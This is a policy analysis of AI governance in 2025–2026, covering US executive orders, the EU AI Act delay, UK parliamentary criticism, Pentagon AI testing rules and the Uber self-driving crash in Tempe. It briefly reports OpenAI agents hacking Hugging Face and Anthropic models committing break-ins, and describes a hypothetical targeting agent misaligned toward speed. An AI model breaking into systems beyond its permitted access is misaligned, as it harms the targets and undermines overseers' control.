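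In December, Trump turned to the American states, several of which had passed AI laws while Congress had passed none. His order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), begins with national and economic "dominance". It made states' eligibility for some federal broadband money depend on their AI laws, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury reports. That law covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care, making it one of the few American laws that deal with high-stakes uses across sectors. Jared Polis, the governor who had signed it, by then supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

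### Why Europe postponed its rules

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closer than any other law to requiring safety research before deployment. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit, policing and border control, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, document the design, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The duties for hiring, policing and similar uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

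An amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The official reason was that the standards weren't ready. An engineer cannot test for an "appropriate level of accuracy" until somebody decides what is appropriate for a given use and how to measure it. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies to do this work by April 2025, and they were late. The difficulty was real. Aviation regulators lack the same methods, and they have spent years on the much narrower problem of certifying a neural network for landing. Without standards, a hospital supplier would have had to guess what compliance meant, which would have been harder for a small firm than for Microsoft.

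In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked the Commission to pause the AI rules for two years. The Commission had already withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the rules. Politicians were worried about European competitiveness generally, and AI rules were an obvious thing to cut.

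The two reasons are hard to separate because many of the same companies made both arguments, but the design of the delay gives some evidence. The Commission first proposed to start the duties a fixed number of months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. That fits the official reason well. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty but don't depend on whether the standards exist. The EU could also have kept the original date and published interim specifications, which the act allows. The missing standards justified some delay, but they don't explain why none of the duties had to start in the meantime, since a company can document its data and test for accuracy without a European standard.

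The delay gives the standards bodies 16 more months, and it also gives companies a reason to release systems early. Under the act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is largely exempt until its design changes significantly (public authorities get a later deadline instead). A company that starts selling its hiring software in November 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same software if sales began in January 2028.

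### Washington starts testing again

At a summit in India in February 2026, the American delegation talked about sovereignty, adoption and exports of American AI, according to LatestLY (2026). Three months later the administration was arranging to test models before release.

In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* reports that the companies would provide versions with reduced or disabled safeguards, so that testers could see capabilities the safeguards would normally hide. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements with the institute in 2024, under its old name.

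Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have gone further, but he postponed it hours before the ceremony. The draft set up a voluntary scheme in which the government could study a new model for 90 days before its public release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes him as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and he worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China. He had reportedly also had calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). A former official told CyberScoop that the administration had created its own difficulty by coming in opposed to guardrails, because it had no better word for what it now wanted.

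He signed a smaller version on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the change as a cut in early access from 90 days to 30. The cut may be less severe than it looks, because the draft's 90 days ended at public release. Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the government gets up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who may have it for a while before the public does. If they have it for two months, the total is about the same as in the draft. But nothing requires that two-month gap, and developers don't have to take part. The order rules out using the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval.

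The order is also mainly about hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classifying the tests may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone. Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, since publishing them would help both hackers and any developer who wanted to train a model specifically to the tests, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good.

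Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. In August, after that meeting, smaller AI labs complained that they were not being kept informed, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

More disclosure would not have fixed everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what it would take to make the federal rules in a blueprint published by OpenAI work. The blueprint's main requirements include evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports that people can compare, and outside audits. The institute objects that these requirements form a sequence "with unstated prerequisites", although they look like a list of obligations. For instance, auditors need an agreed measure before they can audit anything. Europe's standards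 bodies had run into the same difficulty.

### The accord of 29 September

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models, the administration had to act, and the result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

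Outside checks are an improvement on companies assessing themselves, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks it could still gain some legal weight, because voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed (*What's In A Name*, 2026).

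On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It was to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its work on AI crime. The task force's duties include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

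The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each board committee should aim to meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Still, deadlines for safety work of any kind have been rare since 2012.

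### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain decided in 2023 to regulate AI through existing bodies, with no new law and no AI regulator. Since then the government has repeatedly put off legislation, though it has published an *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. During 2026, parliamentary committees told it that this was not enough. In January the Treasury Committee criticised a "wait-and-see" approach to finance, where 75% of firms already used AI, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators' Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that British regulators cannot test an AI system before release or stop its release, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power.

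The most detailed criticism came on 18 November from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for Growth*. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* sets out the ten weaknesses that the MPs found:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or where the risk thresholds lie.
2. The state has no legal power to get access to models.
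3. Nobody independent verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, containment and use inside the company are too weak.
5. High-risk systems need no independently scrutinised safety assessment before deployment.
6. Companies don't have to report incidents and near misses.
7. No authority can restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models that a developer can't recall after release.
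9. Liability is unclear, and people who suffer harm lack good routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Several of the other gaps depend on the first. Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether its models meet it. Experiments cannot settle how much risk is tolerable. The committee wants ministers to decide that, using technical evidence from the institute, and a separate regulator to enforce their decision. The regulator could demand independent verification, pause risky training, or prohibit a deployment.

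The MPs present all this as a policy for growth. They calculate from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They argue that safeguards would give small businesses the confidence to adopt AI, and that Britain could export its skill in testing. Vance said the opposite in Paris. The MPs' argument is plausible for small firms that can't judge a supplier's claims themselves. But the £400 billion figure doesn't show how much of the gain depends on guardrails, or how much a badly run regulator would take away. The committee has asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session, but it can't make law itself and ministers can refuse.

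### Is it a trend or a swing?

Policy on frontier models has swung back and forth, though mostly in what politicians say. Kraus wrote in August 2025 that G7 policy had returned to the enthusiasm of 2016. Ten months later, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported a move the other way. Testing changed less. The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name but gained access to three more companies' models. Binding rules for the largest models have also grown. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include evaluations of the most powerful ones, began to apply in August 2025, and the 2026 amendment kept them. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models as well.

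For learning systems in ordinary high-stakes uses, the movement has been much more consistent. The targets and deadlines for using AI have become more ambitious since 2017, and the broad duties to test it first have slipped. Europe has postponed its rules for hiring and policing software, the US government is fighting Colorado's law in court, and Britain's institute no longer studies bias. The caution of 2026 barely touches any of this. Under the June order and the accord, experts check whether a model can break into a bank or help make a weapon. Nobody has to check whether it misses tumours at a rural hospital. (Sector regulators cover some of that ground, with rules for medical devices and vehicles.)

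One likely reason is that a swarm of agents attacking a company is a single frightening event that raises national security concerns, while wrong decisions about benefits or loans are spread over thousands of people who may never learn that software was involved. The form of a policy also matters. Apart from the 2012 act, nearly every American step in this history was an order, guidance or a promise, which a president can reverse quickly. A statute is harder to undo, but European legislators postponed one a week before it was due to take effect.

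These policy changes don't show how much safety research was gained or lost. Governments publish their orders and targets, but no one seems to have counted the studies that companies dropped because a duty was removed. Europe's rules for AI in hiring, credit and policing are due to start on 2 December 2027, the next fixed date for these systems. If the standards are late again, industry could make the same two arguments for another delay.

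## What has the push for speed done to the testing of military AI?

The main American rule on testing autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive bans neither kind, but designers of both must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapon uses force. Scharre (2023) of the think tank CNAS points out that the Pentagon left this phrase unchanged in the revision.

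### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* already called for rigorous verification and realistic testing in its original 2012 version. Under the 2023 version, developers must test a weapon while they build it. Testers must then try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the software later changes, they must test again to check that the safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or on the battlefield that call for more testing. These duties apply whether the service uses a fast or slow purchasing route.

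These demands are sensible for learning systems because an enemy has every reason to cause distribution shift, through means such as decoys, jamming or new paint. Last year's test results may not hold this year, so the directive also requires proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data.

Three senior officials must also review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still be tested, but the three officials no longer check whether the testing was good enough.

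The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended, and an official in a hurry can decide sooner that this standard has been met. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported a more favorable view among experts, who thought that a new flowchart and a working group had turned a vague review into a procedure people could follow. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon had added no major new limits.

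The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. It probably doesn't cover a language model that helps a headquarters plan a campaign, even if the plan leads to air strikes.

### Project Maven and Replicator

Deputy Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get machine learning into operations quickly. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings. The first algorithms reached units fighting Islamic State by the end of the year. Deploying early was reasonable because the software flagged objects for analysts to check, so a mistake usually wasted a few seconds of an analyst's time, and developers could retrain it on footage from the units that used it.

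Maven later became a system that helps units find targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. The runway networks also did worse at night. Seven years of use had not fixed the problem but had made it measurable, and people who know that the software does poorly in snow can allow for it.

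Replicator had a more ambitious deadline. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the revised directive that January, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. According to The Wall Street Journal, some of the systems were unreliable, others were too expensive or slow to build, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. Skipping tests would not have fixed any of these problems, so Replicator is poor evidence that testing is the main thing delaying autonomous weapons.

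### The memo of 9 January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy, issued as a memo to senior Pentagon leaders (Department of War, 2026). He wants an "AI-first" force and is starting with seven "pace-setting projects". One develops ways of fighting with AI, such as drone swarms. Another builds AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A third gives the department's three million staff access to leading commercial models. Project leaders report monthly and had six months to show users something that worked.

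Officials are to measure these projects by how fast they deploy, how long each improvement cycle takes, how much people use the systems, and how the systems affect missions. None of these measures is an error rate. Poor reliability might show up in the effect on missions, but a project leader who wants a good monthly report gains more from shipping early than from finding a fault.

In the most quoted sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals people intend. A badly aligned targeting agent might learn to propose many targets quickly because its trainers rewarded speed, even though the commander cared more about avoiding mistakes. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was asking the military to use systems whose goals are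 somewhat wrong.

Hegseth may have meant "alignment" as the word is often used in an office, where it means that everybody has agreed to the plan. He uses the verb in roughly this way elsewhere in the memo, where he wants existing AI guidance to align with his directives. He repeated the sentence in a speech at SpaceX that month, just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If he meant agreement, he was willing to go ahead before every committee had signed off. The paragraph around the sentence is about learning speed and adoption rates, which fits that meaning better, but the next paragraph is about frontier models, so the technical meaning remains possible.

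Which meaning Hegseth intended matters less than it might seem, because the people who sign off include the testers. On either reading, he also sets no limit on the imperfection he would accept. Some is unavoidable, since every system in use is imperfectly aligned, and the hard question is how much to accept for which job. His sentence covers both a chatbot that drafts supply orders and an agent that recommends air strikes.

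Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. There is a good argument for this, since an old model keeps its known flaws and soldiers shouldn't have worse tools than civilians do. But a new model can be better on average and still be worse at the task a particular unit relies on, and the unit's tests of the old model won't reveal this. Thirty days is plenty for testing a model that summarises documents. It is enough time to run automated benchmarks and security checks, but not to find out whether officers stop checking a model's advice after three months of good advice. The early access that the government gets under Trump's order of 2 June could give testers a head start, but that order is mainly about hacking.

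In the next clause, Hegseth calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. A blocker to hiring prevents hiring, so a blocker to testing should be something that prevents testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, and removing it would be welcome. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing one of the policies that get in the way. Most readers have taken the clause to mean that testing is itself a blocker. That reading fits the rest of the paragraph, in which Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

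The under secretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Congress has written some tests into law. For example, a major weapon programme can't go into full production until it has finished operational testing. But Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy, so the memo's wording would let the board waive the directive's tests. The deputy secretary's older waiver power covers the directive's senior reviews but not its tests. This doesn't show that the board has ever waived those tests for a weapon, and a lawyer could argue that a board can't override a directive from the deputy secretary.

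The under secretary runs the board that removes obstacles to speed, which fits awkwardly with the official's other duties. Under the directive, the under secretary also oversees the standards for developmental testing and is one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A conscientious official could use this position to distinguish useful tests from pointless paperwork, but if the official were less conscientious, nobody on the board would have the job of objecting.

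Hegseth also redefines "responsible AI" to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that limit lawful military uses. (The second requirement led to the dispute with Anthropic.) He doesn't mention reliability in that paragraph of the memo. The memo leaves Directive 3000.09 in force, so on paper a new autonomous weapon still needs the same tests, but it changes what officials get rewarded for and who can grant exceptions.

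### Fewer people to check the weapons

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to give an independent view of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memo, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of those posts were filled at the time. Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year, and wrote that redundant functions in the office were hurting the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly.

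The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. The testing office's staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, Military Times (2026) reports. The number of weapon programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years.

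The fall looks worse than it is, because some programmes left the office's list after they had finished testing, been cancelled by the Pentagon or merged with others. The office removed others because it decided that they no longer needed oversight. That may have been true, but an office that has lost most of its staff has a motive to think so. Even with fewer programmes, the remaining staff have more to do. There were about 2.5 programmes for each filled civilian post before the cut and about 3.8 afterwards. This measure is crude because it counts administrative staff and leaves out military staff and contractors, but the office had also lost its contractors, at least for a while. GAO found that a stopped contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

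The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They mentioned electronic warfare as one gap. Hegseth's reorganisation also eliminated a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies, while the office built up new units for cyber and space.

Test oversight is thinnest for fast-track programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a purchasing route that lets the services build and field new equipment quickly by skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the test office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. On paper, Directive 3000.09 prevents this for autonomous weapons, because its testing requirements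 apply on every route. But the service that wants the weapon is responsible for meeting them, and for most fast-track programmes no independent office checks the work.

GAO reviewed the testing of all weapons, and most of the programmes on the list, such as bombers and ships, aren't AI programmes. The fall from 265 to 173 programmes therefore can't show how many learning systems have lost an independent check. GAO also relied partly on interviews with staff who had just lost most of their colleagues and had reason to be unhappy. It found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortcomings, but reported no confirmed case of this. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because the office that looks for them has lost most of its staff.

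### Who is responsible for responsible AI?

GAO's second review, published on 14 October 2026, covered the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines consist of six tenets from a 2021 memo and a plan for carrying them out. The tenets call for oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a restructuring that moved the AI office under the same under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board.

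The AI memo can't be the only cause of this. The Pentagon authorised the ten posts in 2023. The council that coordinates the work stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, because staff were busy with other tasks such as guidance on generative AI. The council resumed meeting in August 2025, under Hegseth. Responsible AI seems to have been a low priority for two administrations, and the push for speed made it less likely that anybody would fix this.

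GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks with using the system in operations. Finding risks is what a good team does, so it would be more useful to know about the rest. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, which is a worse sign, because monitoring is how developers catch failures they couldn't test for. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

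The tenets aren't binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report on KJZZ's website that they are in a memo and not a department instruction. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Britain's Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. Its *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) assesses how mature the ministry's own practices are, which is less independent than an outside review.

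According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026), GAO warned that staffing shortages could slow the fielding of AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that people should consider responsible AI "the same as operationally effective AI". He is right about reliability, because a targeting system that misses tanks in snow is useless as well as dangerous, and its users will stop trusting it.

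### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth made his argument most clearly in November 2025, when he announced a new system for buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said, according to Military Times. Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or produces something that doesn't work well. Operational risk is the chance that soldiers lose a fight, or die in it, because they lacked what they needed. A traditional programme spends years reducing acquisition risk. If a war starts in the meantime, troops fight with old equipment, and nobody records any resulting deaths as a consequence of testing.

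The argument for speed is strong for cheap equipment. If one of three drone designs fails, the Pentagon can drop it and buy more of the other two, but it can't throw away an aircraft carrier. Software is even cheaper to replace. Long test programmes also work poorly against an enemy who changes tactics every few weeks, because the tactics tested against are out of date by the time the report is ready.

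Hegseth's alternative is "continuous field experimentation", in which units get a system early, report problems within days and receive a new version. This can produce better evidence than laboratory testing, because the system faces real weather, interference and tired operators. The National Academies concluded that some failures only appear in use. AI might also prevent some mistakes that people already make. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes experts' hopes that software could check a proposed target against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. An estimated 120 children died in a strike this year on a school next to a naval base in Minab, Iran. Nothing in the report suggests that AI chose the target, and such a check might conceivably have helped.

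Like Hegseth, GAO wants troops to get weapons sooner, and in December 2025 it made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies to achieve this, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). But GAO wanted to do it by improving testing, which needs people and equipment, and seven months earlier Hegseth had cut the office that oversees testing.

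Field experiments help people learn about failures they can see. When a drone loses its signal and crashes, the operator knows within seconds. When a targeting system mistakes a farmer's truck for a missile launcher, the screen may show a successful strike, and the error is discovered weeks later or never, because the people who could report it are dead or on the other side. More use doesn't fix this, because each unnoticed error enters the data as a success. A unit also can't learn much about very rare failures from a few weeks of trials. Hegseth's method is therefore well suited to navigation, jamming and logistics, but poorly suited to telling soldiers from civilians, where somebody has to build a test with known answers first.

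Directive 3000.09 has a related gap. Its senior review comes before "fielding", which it defines as operational use and distinguishes from tests, exercises and experiments. A service that gives an autonomous weapon to a combat unit as an experiment might argue that it hasn't fielded the weapon. That argument would be weak if the unit fired the weapon at an enemy, since that is operational use in the ordinary sense. But it would be easier to make under a strategy that treats experiments as the normal way to deploy.

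### Ukraine's shorter route

Ukraine has tried something close to Hegseth's method, out of necessity. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot in the last part of the flight, so Ukrainian firms added software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres without the pilot. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The government also shortened the approval process for new drones, and manufacturers get reports from the front within days.

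Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selects the target. Its most common failure is a miss, which costs a few hundred dollars and is obvious to the pilot. Many of these drones fly over a front line that most civilians have left. In those conditions, waiting for thorough testing would probably have led to far more Ukrainian deaths than it prevented.

The case for speed applies less well to a country at peace or one fighting over foreign cities. American forces usually have time to test a weapon before they need it. The estimate for Ukraine covers how many drones reached a target, but not how many of those targets were correct. The case supports fielding cheap guidance software quickly in a war of survival. Quick deployment of an AI agent that picks targets from intelligence reports would need a separate argument.

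### The June memorandum and the new command

The Pentagon moved towards more autonomy in April 2026, when it revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, which isn't public. According to NDTV, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice rather than future systems.

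On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. It requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". They must also put rigorous testing in place and make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability here means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had played down imperfect alignment, though it is unclear whether he meant alignment in this technical sense.

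Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the testing language as a departure from earlier policy, while *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) gives two more mixed accounts. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review under Directive 3000.09, finds more continuity than change and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the responsible parts.

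Horowitz's reading is the most convincing. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and the White House wants a dedicated test range, if Congress funds it. But the memorandum doesn't set a minimum level of reliability or specify what happens when a deadline for adoption comes before the test results. Still, Hegseth has to bring the Pentagon's policies into line with the memorandum, which outranks his January memo, so a tester under pressure to hurry can now cite a presidential document.

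The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. In June, Horowitz wrote that an update made sense given how fast the technology was changing, but that everything depended on its content, which was still unknown. The directive's usefulness to testers depends on whether its duties still apply on every purchasing route, whether a changed algorithm still needs new tests, and who can grant a waiver. On 21 September, three Democratic senators wrote that recent events had made them more concerned about agencies putting AI adoption ahead of AI governance.

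Nine days later Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable its planners issued on 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. The other dates Vincent lists are for guidance for the forces, careers in robotics and talks with Congress, and none concerns testing.

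A single command could improve testing by running one set of trials for a drone that several services want to buy, and by collecting the failure reports now scattered among them. But it could also end up writing its own requirements and judging its own products. Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a military service, probably including the power to buy equipment. That requires legislation, although the planners wrote that he could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. GAO has already asked lawmakers to consider whether the test office should have an explicit duty to oversee fast-track programmes, and a bill to create the command would be an obvious place to decide that.

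## Were self-driving cars put on public roads too early?

No federal rule requires a company to run realistic tests before it puts a self-driving car on an American street, though the Pentagon requires such tests before it fields an autonomous weapon. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes and lights and can demand recalls, while the states license drivers. Neither role clearly covers a car driven by software, and the states acted before the federal government did.

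### The states open their roads

Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in June 2011, after Google lobbied for it, and licensed a Google Prius for testing the following May. California passed its own law in September 2012, and its testing rules took effect two years later. Both states required companies to get a permit and keep a trained person at the wheel during tests.

In May 2013 NHTSA strongly advised states to allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing, according to Laurenza in *NHTSA's Drive For Automated Vehicle Safety*. Computerworld reported that the agency wanted states to require, among other things, that a test car be able to warn its driver of a malfunction and hand over control quickly, and that it not disable any safety feature required by federal law. The advice was sensible, but the last condition didn't cover the newest safety features, such as automatic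 emergency braking, because federal law didn't require them.

By 2016 the agency was preparing for wider use. NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016) still called rigorous testing essential, but also promised the industry guidance on fully autonomous vehicles within six months. The policy that followed in September contained a 15-point safety assessment for companies and a model for state laws, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Transportation (DOT). Officials expected companies to submit the assessments voluntarily at first and thought they might require them later. In the 2017 version, NHTSA cut the list to 12 points and told companies it would not approve or reject their submissions.

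Arizona's rules were even looser. Governor Doug Ducey's August 2015 order required only that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. Companies didn't have to apply. In December 2016 Uber began giving rides in San Francisco in self-driving cars without the $150 testing permit, arguing that a car with a person at the wheel didn't need one. California revoked the cars' registrations. Uber sent them to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed them and mocked California's bureaucracy.

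### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system and one employee at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, reconstructed what the software did in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

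| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
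| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of somebody walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. The car was still almost 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. Simple arithmetic gives a stopping distance of a little over 40 metres within the braking limits Uber had set, so a correct prediction even then would have let the car stop in time.

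The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, but it was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making its cars brake hard unnecessarily. The employee was supposed to take over during that second, but the system didn't warn her that it had begun. After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision, not when it could only reduce the impact.

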